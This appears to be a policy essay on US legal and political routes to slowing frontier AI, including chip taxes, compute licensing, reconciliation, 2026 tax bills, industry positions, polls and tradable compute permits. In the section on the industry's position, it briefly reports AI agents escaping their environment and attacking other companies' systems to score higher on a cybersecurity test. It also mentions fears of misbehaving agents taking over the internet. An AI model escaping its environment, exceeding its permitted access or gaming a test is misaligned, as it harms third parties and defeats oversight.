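Congress's commerce power is broad enough for a training license. Developers buy chips and sell services across state lines, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that people grew at home for their own use. The health insurance case, *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), doesn't help developers, because the Court objected to forcing inactive people to buy something, and a company running 29,000 accelerators is already active.

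An agency would have much more trouble creating the license on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a policy of great economic or political importance. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine against the tariffs, while the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. An agency that used an old law about defense production or consumer protection to halt training runs worth hundreds of millions of dollars would invite the same objection. The safest course is for Congress itself to require approval before anyone begins a training run above a stated amount of compute.

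Definitions have mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. If a federal law copied California's definition of training compute, a judge, rather than the agency, would decide whether private synthetic data counts. That decision would determine whether the model built in stages in the earlier example crosses the threshold. Congress can still give an agency such choices if it does so expressly, for instance by authorizing it to define "training compute" and to revise the definition as methods change.

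Congress must also give the agency enough guidance. The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) objected to a fund for telephone and internet service because the Federal Communications Commission sets the amount that companies pay into it. The Court upheld the fund six to three. It kept the established test, which requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and refused to require a numerical limit whenever an agency raises money. An adjustable threshold or tax rate should pass this test if the law states its purpose and the factors to consider. Three justices wanted a stricter test, so either would be easier to defend if Congress also set a range, as suggested earlier.

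The same ruling is also relevant to private verifiers. A private company calculated the fund's needs, but the Commission could reject its figures. A licensing law that relies on outside organizations should likewise leave the final decision to officials.

If a licensing law includes large fines, it should let the agency sue for them in federal court, in case judges extend *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) to AI developers. The Supreme Court held in *Jarkesy* that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties.

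### Claims that code and models are speech

Developers could also argue that a license restricts free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts have less experience with AI models. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

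A training threshold is easier to defend in court than a rule about what models may say, because it applies to the amount of computation used, whatever the training data is about. Researchers study a model's parameters, but nobody reads them to learn the developer's opinions. Developers would have a stronger free-speech argument against a rule that required approval to publish a model, or that let officials refuse a license because of the views the model might express.

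If a court treated training or publication as speech, the license would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, allows such systems only if the censor decides quickly, bears the burden of proof and goes promptly to court. A law that made developers prove their models safe and let applications wait for months would fail this test. A drafter can't fully meet the test without giving up much of the license's power to slow AI, but a firm deadline and fast court review would help against milder versions of the free-speech claim.

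A general chip tax raises few First Amendment problems, but narrowing it could create some. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on paper and ink used by newspapers. The first $100,000 of supplies each year was exempt, so only a few papers paid the tax, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. A chip tax that exempts a large quantity of chips would be safer if it covered weather companies and banks as well as chatbot developers.

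### How the 2023 threshold disappeared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23, and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed.

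The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made developers report every quarter, but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He didn't need a vote, a public comment period or evidence that the threshold had failed, though a completed rule would have taken longer to remove.

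### Federal law and state AI laws

The states have kept their own thresholds, and the federal government has tried to restrict them. A budget bill would have banned the enforcement of many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to override them.

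An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override, or preempt, state law by statute, and an agency can do so only within the authority Congress has given it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center makes this argument against the administration's efforts. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption law for AI, so California's SB 53 remained in force.

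Proposals in Congress have moved away from preempting state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three main federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws.

A federal licensing law should specify whether states can set stricter limits. If it doesn't, developers will argue that a federal approval to train at 3 × 10^26 FLOP overrides a state limit of 10^26. A federal chip tax wouldn't raise this conflict, since a company can pay the tax and still follow state safety rules. If the federal license is the only one allowed, a later administration could leave developers with no restriction by approving every application.

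### A simple majority or sixty votes

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Tax bills can avoid this through budget reconciliation, which Faivre and Cen count as a significant advantage of taxing AI. It works in four steps:

1. The House and Senate pass a budget resolution that tells certain committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by stated amounts.
2. Those committees write the changes, and the budget committees usually combine them into one bill.
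3. The Senate debates the bill for at most 20 hours, votes on amendments, and passes it by a simple majority.
4. The president signs or vetoes it like any other bill.

The Byrd rule keeps policy unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on the objection, and if it is upheld, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

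A 20 percent chip tax would raise tens of billions of dollars a year, so its revenue would be hard to call incidental, even if its sponsors mainly wanted to slow AI. A licensing law would probably fail that test. If 100 applicants each paid a $1 million fee, the government would receive $100 million, but the law's main purpose would be to let the government stop training runs worth far more. Parts of a chip tax could also fail. Reports that the IRS needs to calculate the tax would probably be allowed, but a safety registry of who was using each chip might not be.

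A later majority can undo a tax in the same way. In 2017, Congress used reconciliation to cut the payment for going without health insurance to zero starting in 2019, seven years after the Supreme Court upheld it. In 2022, Congress used reconciliation to enact a charge on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 a ton. In July 2025, it used reconciliation again to postpone the charge until 2034, before the first payments were due.

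A chip tax is somewhat protected from repeal because it raises revenue. The Byrd rule bars provisions in a reconciliation bill that increase the deficit after the period the budget covers, usually ten years, so a permanent repeal would need savings elsewhere in the bill. A licensing requirement has stronger protection on paper, because repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

### Statute, agency rule or executive order

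| Form | Chip tax | Compute license | How a new government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Strong legal basis; can pass by simple majority | Strong if Congress requires the license itself; normally needs 60 votes | Another statute, by simple majority for the tax and normally 60 votes for the license |
| Agency rule | Can define taxable chips or apply a formula, but can't create the tax | Can set details and adjust the threshold; vulnerable without clear authority | New rule with public comment and reasons, often a year or more |
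| Executive order or proclamation | Tariff on imports only, under a law such as Section 232 | Can order reports under existing laws, but almost certainly can't require approval for domestic training | The next president's signature |

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, with the president's signature, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. A rule finished in a president's last months can still be open to this procedure when the next Congress meets. If an agency lowered its training-compute threshold by rule every January, each change would face this risk. Putting the schedule of reductions in the statute would avoid it.

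A hostile administration can also leave a statute in place and stop enforcing it, as happened with the firearms registry in October. Courts rarely order an agency to bring enforcement cases. A tax is somewhat harder to ignore, because large importers routinely file returns and their auditors would expect them to record any tax owed. A later administration could still collect it for several years. With a license, officials can approve every application. Congress could make that harder by requiring them to publish the evidence for each approval and by letting state attorneys general sue developers that train without a license.

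## Finding votes for a tax or a license

A chip tax could pass the Senate by a simple majority, while a license would normally need 60 votes. Either would need support from members who want to slow AI. In 2026, most members of Congress who proposed taxing AI wanted money for workers and for communities near data centers. The members most worried about dangerous models generally proposed testing, approval or bans instead.

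### The tax proposals of 2026

| Sponsor | What the tax applies to | Who pays | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Energy used by data centers | Data-center companies | Health care, education, jobs |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centers' gross receipts | Data-center operators | Help for affected workers and communities |
| Reps. Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs | Tokens or AI revenue | Large AI companies | A public jobs program |
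| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Company stock | AI companies with receipts above $200 million | A public share of AI wealth |

Warren made her proposal in a *Time* column in May. She wrote that taxing AI could help build a country with guaranteed jobs and health care for everyone, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, she added free education, apprenticeships and stronger unemployment insurance.

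In August Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill for a similar tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, as Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The accelerator in the earlier example uses about 52,600 kilowatt-hours in four years, so its owner would pay $526 in tax, compared with $6,000 under a 20 percent chip tax.

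Virginia has enacted the country's first excise tax on data-center electricity. Legislators passed it in a budget deal that kept the state's sales-tax exemption for certain data-center equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The state therefore taxes data centers while still encouraging companies to build them.

Wyden's plan also "will not end data center development," according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). It would remove several tax breaks and charge operators a low single-digit percentage of their receipts. A company that trains models in its own data center has no receipts from that work, so the largest operators and customers would owe tax on at least a minimum amount, based on costs plus a profit margin.

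That rule would cover frontier training, but the charge would be small. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators that rents for $2 per chip-hour brings in about $350 million a year, so a 3 percent tax on that revenue would raise about $10.5 million. If the tax raised the cost of compute by 3 percent, progress at the rates used earlier would offset the increase in about five days.

The House bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), ties its tax rate to unemployment. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), while unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would owe the higher of 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million, unless its tokens were worth more than $15 billion. Both rates rise with unemployment so that the jobs program can grow when more people need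 it, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Casar has written that he wants an AI tax partly "to slow down job loss," so revenue isn't his only aim. But his office describes a tax on what AI companies sell, so a laboratory could train a larger model for its own research without owing more tax until the model earned money.

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each covered company issue enough new stock to a federal fund to give the public half of the company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. The bill would cover companies that develop or sell a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training became more efficient. It also covers data centers, advanced robotics and AI chips, so it could apply to chipmakers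 too.

Of the four, this bill could have the largest effect on frontier training, because the shares come with votes. A seven-member commission would choose directors for each company, who could put public safety ahead of profit and presumably vote to delay a training run. However, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, so it probably couldn't make them all slow down together.

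### The case against taxing AI

The opponents include several research organizations that favor free markets or rapid technological progress. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would hold back productivity, push investment abroad and do little to protect tax revenue, and that the mass unemployment it is meant to address is unlikely to happen. ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax receipts declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

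In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) adds that there isn't enough AI spending to tax. One optimistic forecast puts it at $1.4 trillion next year, less than the federal deficit, and a high tax would send much of it overseas. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to treating computing like cigarettes, because computing also helps people discover drugs and translate languages. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu of the Tax Foundation compares an AI excise to a tax designed to slow the railroads. He would rather make it easier for companies to hire and retrain workers.

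Supporters reply that a tax tied to unemployment doesn't depend on a forecast. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backs the House bill, says the tax will raise little if the predictions of job losses are wrong. Many economists argue that raising corporate taxes would be more efficient. When the New York Times put this objection to Casar in *The A.I. Token Tax*, he replied that AI use would grow along with the job losses it caused, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

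In response to the concern that investment will move abroad, Wyden's staff argue that construction will continue, citing the roughly $700 billion that the largest data-center companies are expected to spend this year. That argument also implies that the tax would do little to slow AI. The staff haven't yet decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers.

Many of the opponents' points concern jobs and revenue, so they don't address the case for a tax meant to prevent a catastrophe. A regulatory tax can succeed while raising little money, and a society might accept lower productivity to avoid a disaster. The objection about foreign investment is more serious for such a tax, because a dangerous model trained in another country can still do harm in the United States.

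Republican senators disagree about AI taxes. Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere, perhaps to China. Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad." He also cosponsored the 2025 bill for mandatory federal testing, so he is one of the few members who might support either approach.

### How a tax that slows AI loses revenue

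Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves less to tax. A tax that raises a lot of money probably leaves most AI use in place. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

A simple model shows where the conflict begins. It assumes that buyers would spend $400 billion a year on accelerators without a tax, close to Nvidia's annualized data-center sales in its latest quarter. It also assumes that the pre-tax price stays the same and that the number of chips sold is proportional to 1/(1 + t)², where t is the tax rate, so a 1 percent rise in the price including tax cuts the number sold by about 2 percent.

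| Tax rate | Fall in chips sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | $56 billion |
| 100% | 75% | $100 billion |
| 300% | 94% | $75 billion |
| 900% | 99% | $36 billion |

Raising the tax rate both slows AI and increases revenue until the rate reaches 100 percent, so supporters of either aim could vote together for a tax of 20 percent. Above 100 percent, each increase slows AI further but reduces revenue. If buyers respond less to price, revenue starts to fall only at a higher rate. If a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 1 percent or less, raising the tax never reduces revenue.

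The two aims also lead to different designs, even at a low tax rate. A government that wants steady revenue should tax something broad that will keep growing, such as sales of AI services. A government that wants to slow frontier AI should tax R&D compute or the fastest chips, at a rate that rises on a schedule. It should also avoid promising the money to a permanent program, because the program would need new funding as soon as the tax worked.

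Governments can become protective of an industry that pays them. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered the tobacco company Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might miss a $2.6 billion payment to the states, due under a settlement of their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. More than thirty states then asked for a smaller bond.

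Sanders's fund would give the public a similar interest in the AI industry's growth. It could spend 5 percent of its average value each year. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) suggests monthly payments of $1,000 per person. Paying that to 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, which at that rate would require a fund worth more than $80 trillion. The fund could reach that value only if AI became enormously profitable, so people who counted on the payments would have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

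### A tax that can become a subsidy

Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a tax that does not require settling the disagreement about jobs. They extend an economic model of automation and find that a fixed AI tax does a lot of damage if AI turns out to help workers, and that a fixed subsidy does a lot of damage if AI replaces them. They therefore propose a national sales tax on AI use that applies when real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fall and becomes a subsidy when they rise. An independent body would set the rate based on changes in wages or in unemployment caused by AI. Choi and Connell would also tax labor and capital more equally.

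Suppose AI use is taxed at twice the percentage fall in real wages, or subsidized at twice the percentage rise. If wages fall 3 percent, the tax is 6 percent. If they rise 2 percent, the subsidy is 4 percent. People who expect AI to raise real wages can vote for the rule because they expect the subsidy, and people who expect AI to lower them can vote for it because they expect the tax. Choi and Connell say it is the only policy they compared that both groups should be willing to commit to in advance.

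The rule wouldn't attract people whose main worry is catastrophe, because its trigger is wages. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might arrive in a year when wages were rising, and the government would then be subsidizing AI use. Wages wouldn't show the danger until after an attack. The independent body would also have trouble with its ordinary work, which requires separating AI's effect on unemployment from those of interest rates, trade and everything else.

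### Who supports licenses and bans

People who want the government to have the power to approve or stop frontier models mostly worry about losing control of AI or about its use in attacks. They include both Republicans and Democrats. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an AI licensing system in 2023. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

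Some supporters of a slowdown would restrict data centers instead. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centers, which Becker describes as more aggressive than Wyden's tax. A moratorium would attract voters who object to noise or electricity prices, but AI developers could keep using their existing data centers.

The industry's own staff are another source of support. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 people had signed the open letter from employees of frontier developers, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Many of them want something milder than a ban, so a legislator would be wrong to count all the signers as supporters of a moratorium. The AI safety writer Daniel Eth, quoted by TheZvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not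 bolting a rocket engine onto it.

The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet the administration has held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about what it could do. It described these decisions as made with few rules and little transparency. A licensing bill could appeal to some companies by making a power the government already uses more predictable.

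### The industry's position since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and take licenses away from companies that broke safety rules. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency. Later that year, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman and the heads of other laboratories of trying to use regulation to control the industry.

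OpenAI moved away from the idea over the next two years. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership.

The mood changed again after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and attacked other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Altman then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

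Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for binding rules in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with government power to block their release. It discussed taxes separately, as a way to fund income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. Like most of the tax sponsors in Congress, he would use a tax to share the gains from AI and rely on other rules to control the danger.

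Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now, he wrote, AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

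In his November follow-up essay, Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asked instead for a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

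Companies have a reason to want a law. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and competitors that privately agree to hold back may violate antitrust law. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. A government limit would bind all of them, so they wouldn't need a private agreement.

### Would a license protect the leaders?

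Karpf (2026) isn't reassured by these endorsements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that competition for customers and investors is making AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his plan.

A license could keep competitors out even if officials applied it fairly. Suppose the leading company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Congress then forbids new training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The leader keeps its model, but no rival may train one with as much compute. Exempting small companies wouldn't help, because a successful challenger would outgrow the exemption. Congress could reduce the leader's advantage by limiting how it uses its existing model for research, or by letting rivals catch up to a fixed level before freezing everyone's progress.

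A chip tax can favor incumbents too. If it applies only to new sales, Google owes nothing on the millions of accelerators it has already bought, while a newcomer that buys 100,000 chips pays an extra $600 million at a tax of $6,000 per chip. The newcomer can still proceed if it finds the money, but a company refused a license can't.

Other critics think Anthropic's earlier proposals were too weak. When Amodei still favored starting with transparency laws, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* observed that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass one. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, which might leave no time for stricter laws afterward. Legislators therefore hear some critics say the industry wants too much regulation and others say it wants too little.

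### What polls show

Several polls have found broad support for slower or more closely regulated AI, but the questions differ.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, about 2,400 US adults | Should a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| April 2023 | Same poll | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
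| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, about 1,000 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup, about 3,100 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% as fast as possible |

The first question comes closest to licensing, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company can sell it, but the question doesn't mention approval before training. In the same poll, support was 19 points lower for a pause. The Gallup question also mentions data security, which is popular on its own, so the 80 percent includes people who don't care how fast AI advances.

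In a March 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, 76 percent of respondents were concerned about AI-enabled government surveillance. In a June poll of working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 73 percent worried about job losses and 85 percent supported large retraining programs, Common Dreams reported. These answers suggest that voters might be receptive to the House jobs bill, but they don't show that the same voters would accept a tax high enough to slow frontier training.

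None of these questions mentions a chip tax or the downsides of a slowdown. A more useful poll would give the same people a choice between a 20 percent chip tax, a license for the largest training runs and no new law, and describe the likely effects of each on prices, jobs and safety.

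## Combining a tax, license fees and tradable permits

A government could tax accelerators, license the largest training runs and sell permits for research compute at the same time. Whether this would slow AI more than a single instrument depends mostly on whether the rules apply to the same compute. A chip tax and a license mostly cover different activities, and the agencies that run them can share records. But if a strict cap already limits some compute, a tax on that compute mainly moves money from developers to the government.

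Faivre and Cen argue that taxes should complement other AI rules, not replace them. A company can treat a tax as a fee and continue the taxed activity while it is profitable, and may even feel entitled to do so because it has paid. They think this matters most when money can't undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development. Many of the other rules depend on auditors, tests and standards that will take years to develop, while the tax system already has forms, auditors and penalties. A tax could therefore start sooner and fill part of the gap until those rules are ready.

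### How a chip tax can help a license

A licensing agency can use tax records to find out who might need a license. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so a company needs roughly 8,000 H100s to finish one within a year. The agency could compare a list of everyone who has bought more than that with the license applications it has received. A cautious agency would set the cutoff at about 1,600 chips, which is enough to finish the run in a year at full utilization and 8-bit precision.

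The list would show who owns chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Tax records would help the agency check the cloud companies' reports. If a company has paid tax on 100,000 chips and reports renting out 60,000, the agency can ask who is using the other 40,000. Congress would have to authorize sharing the tax records, because federal law generally bars the IRS from giving tax return information to other agencies.

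A chip tax also applies below the license threshold. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs no license under a threshold of 10^26, but its compute costs about $126 million. A 20 percent chip tax would add about $11 million if the cloud company passed it on. The tax also applies to the experiments that precede the run and to efficient frontier models below the threshold. Developers would still have a reason to stop just short of 10^26, because the license adds a delay at that point.

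The government could also refund part of the tax to developers that accept audits. The developer with 29,000 H100s in the earlier example pays $174 million in chip tax, so a 25 percent rebate would be worth $43.5 million, probably far more than an audit would cost. But a rebate for every licensed training run would make the largest runs cheaper, which defeats the purpose of the tax. A rebate makes more sense for something the law doesn't already require, such as an audit of a run below the threshold. Faivre and Cen consider a similar idea, a lower tax for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies may learn to pass the benchmarks without reducing the risk.

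### Fees that pay for the regulator

The US nuclear and drug regulators already get much of their money from the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover about 100 percent of its annual budget through fees, apart from some excluded items, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Its fiscal 2026 budget is $971.5 million, and it charges $337 per hour of professional staff time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Each operating power reactor also owes an annual fee of about $5.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

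Congress authorized fees for prescription drugs in 1992. In fiscal year 2027, a company will pay $4.6 million for an application that includes clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The agency expects about $1.5 billion in base revenue from its drug fees that year (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). Application fees provide 20 percent of the revenue and annual program fees provide the rest, according to a Federal Register notice.

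Reviewing training runs would be cheap by comparison. If ten specialists spent two months on an application, their 3,200 or so hours would cost $1.1 million at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate. That is less than 1 percent of the $140 million compute cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Fifteen applications a year would bring in about $16 million in fees. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive at most $10 million from the 2026 appropriations that Faivre and Cen cite.

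A fee of that size would pay for the review but wouldn't discourage anyone from training. A chip tax would raise far more than the regulator needs. In the earlier model, a 20 percent tax raises $56 billion a year, and an AI agency as large as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would spend less than 2 percent of that. The cost of oversight therefore justifies only a very small tax, and a higher rate needs another justification. Unless the law earmarks the money, Congress can spend it on something else.

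An agency funded by application fees has a reason to want more applications. Suppose it needs $100 million a year and expects 15 applications. If only five arrive, it loses two-thirds of its income, just when a slowdown may be working. If it copied the drug regulator's split, each of the 15 applications would cost $1.3 million, and five frontier developers would each pay an annual fee of $16 million, whether or not they planned a large run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses something close to the annual fee by making large frontier developers share the regulator's costs.

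Fees can also give the industry influence over how quickly officials work. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates review-time goals with drug companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 rule caps some service fees and charges applicants for advanced reactors only $154 an hour for certain work. The commission says the rule supports an executive order on streamlining its operations. A government that wanted to slow AI development would have to resist similar bargains.

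### Calero's layered design

Felipe Calero combines a tax with several limits in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. His design has four parts:

- **A cap on R&D compute.** Each company may use only a stated number of FLOP for research and development in a year, including failed runs.
- **A progressive tax below the cap.** The tax starts above the amount that small companies use, and the rate rises as a company approaches the cap.
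- **A cap on single training runs.** This stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. It also works sooner, because limits on research take longer to affect what models can do.
- **A higher allowance for approved safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A company that shows it can manage faster progress may use more R&D compute.

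He would let the government adjust all of these as evidence comes in, either through automatic triggers or along a planned path that officials could override. He proposes a separate tax on the use of highly capable models in case they cause mass unemployment.

Calero gives no figures, so these are only an illustration. One unit is 10^26 FLOP and costs $140 million. The first four units are untaxed, the next two are taxed at 25 percent, the two after that at 50 percent, and the rest at 100 percent. The annual cap is 10 units, or 12 with an approved safety case, and no single run may exceed two.

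| R&D compute in a year | Cost of compute | Tax | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | $420 million | $0 | Yes |
| 6 units | $840 million | $70 million | Yes |
| 10 units | $1,400 million | $490 million | Yes |
| 12 units | $1,680 million | $770 million | Only with an approved safety case |

The tax and the cap would reduce use at different companies. A company that would otherwise use seven units might cut back to six because of the tax. If a company would use 15 units even with the tax, the cap would limit it to 10, and the tax would raise revenue from it without reducing its use further.

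Calero has doubts about classifying compute, because synthetic data might improve the next model or serve customers, and a company's finance department may use the same models as its researchers. He would count any compute that the company controls if the results benefit R&D in some way. An auditor could check the total by subtracting inference compute from all the compute the company owns. That check fails if the company labels research as inference. A huge training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the cap on single runs.

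Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring publication. In one of their proposals, a company must spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities without any tax. The company must publish the results and code of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so if it used the safety share for capabilities research, its competitors would benefit too.

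Calero also expects companies to split up to get around the limits. In the illustration, a company that divides into three can use six units in each part, or 18 in total, and pay $210 million in tax. As a single company, it could use only 10 units and would pay $490 million. The design therefore needs a rule that counts related companies as one. Calero thinks the government might also need a limit for the whole field, because researchers publish their methods and ideas spread between companies.

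The allowance for safety cases depends on who approves them. Lifland and colleagues would go further and limit estimated risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps about a 1 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month. They expect companies to pressure the assessors, and they worry that officials could use such subjective judgments against a company they disliked. A compute limit is cruder, but evidence of a violation is harder to dispute.

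### How tradable permits would work

With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of compute and lets developers buy and sell shares of it, whereas a developer can't transfer its allowance under a company cap like Calero's. A permit might cover 10^24 FLOP of R&D compute, or only compute used in training runs above a threshold. At the end of the year, each developer would have to hand in enough permits to cover the compute it had used, or pay a penalty for any shortfall.

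*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes requiring permits for high-stakes training runs, with a multiplier that adjusts the number of permits for risk. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

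The multiplier rewards safety but raises the total computation that the permits allow. If the government issues permits for 100 units of computation and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, developers can use 125 units. The regulator would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, or accept more computation in exchange for them.

The government also has to decide who gets the permits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe two common ways of giving them away:

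Grandfathering: A = γ × H

Benchmarking: A = O × B × C

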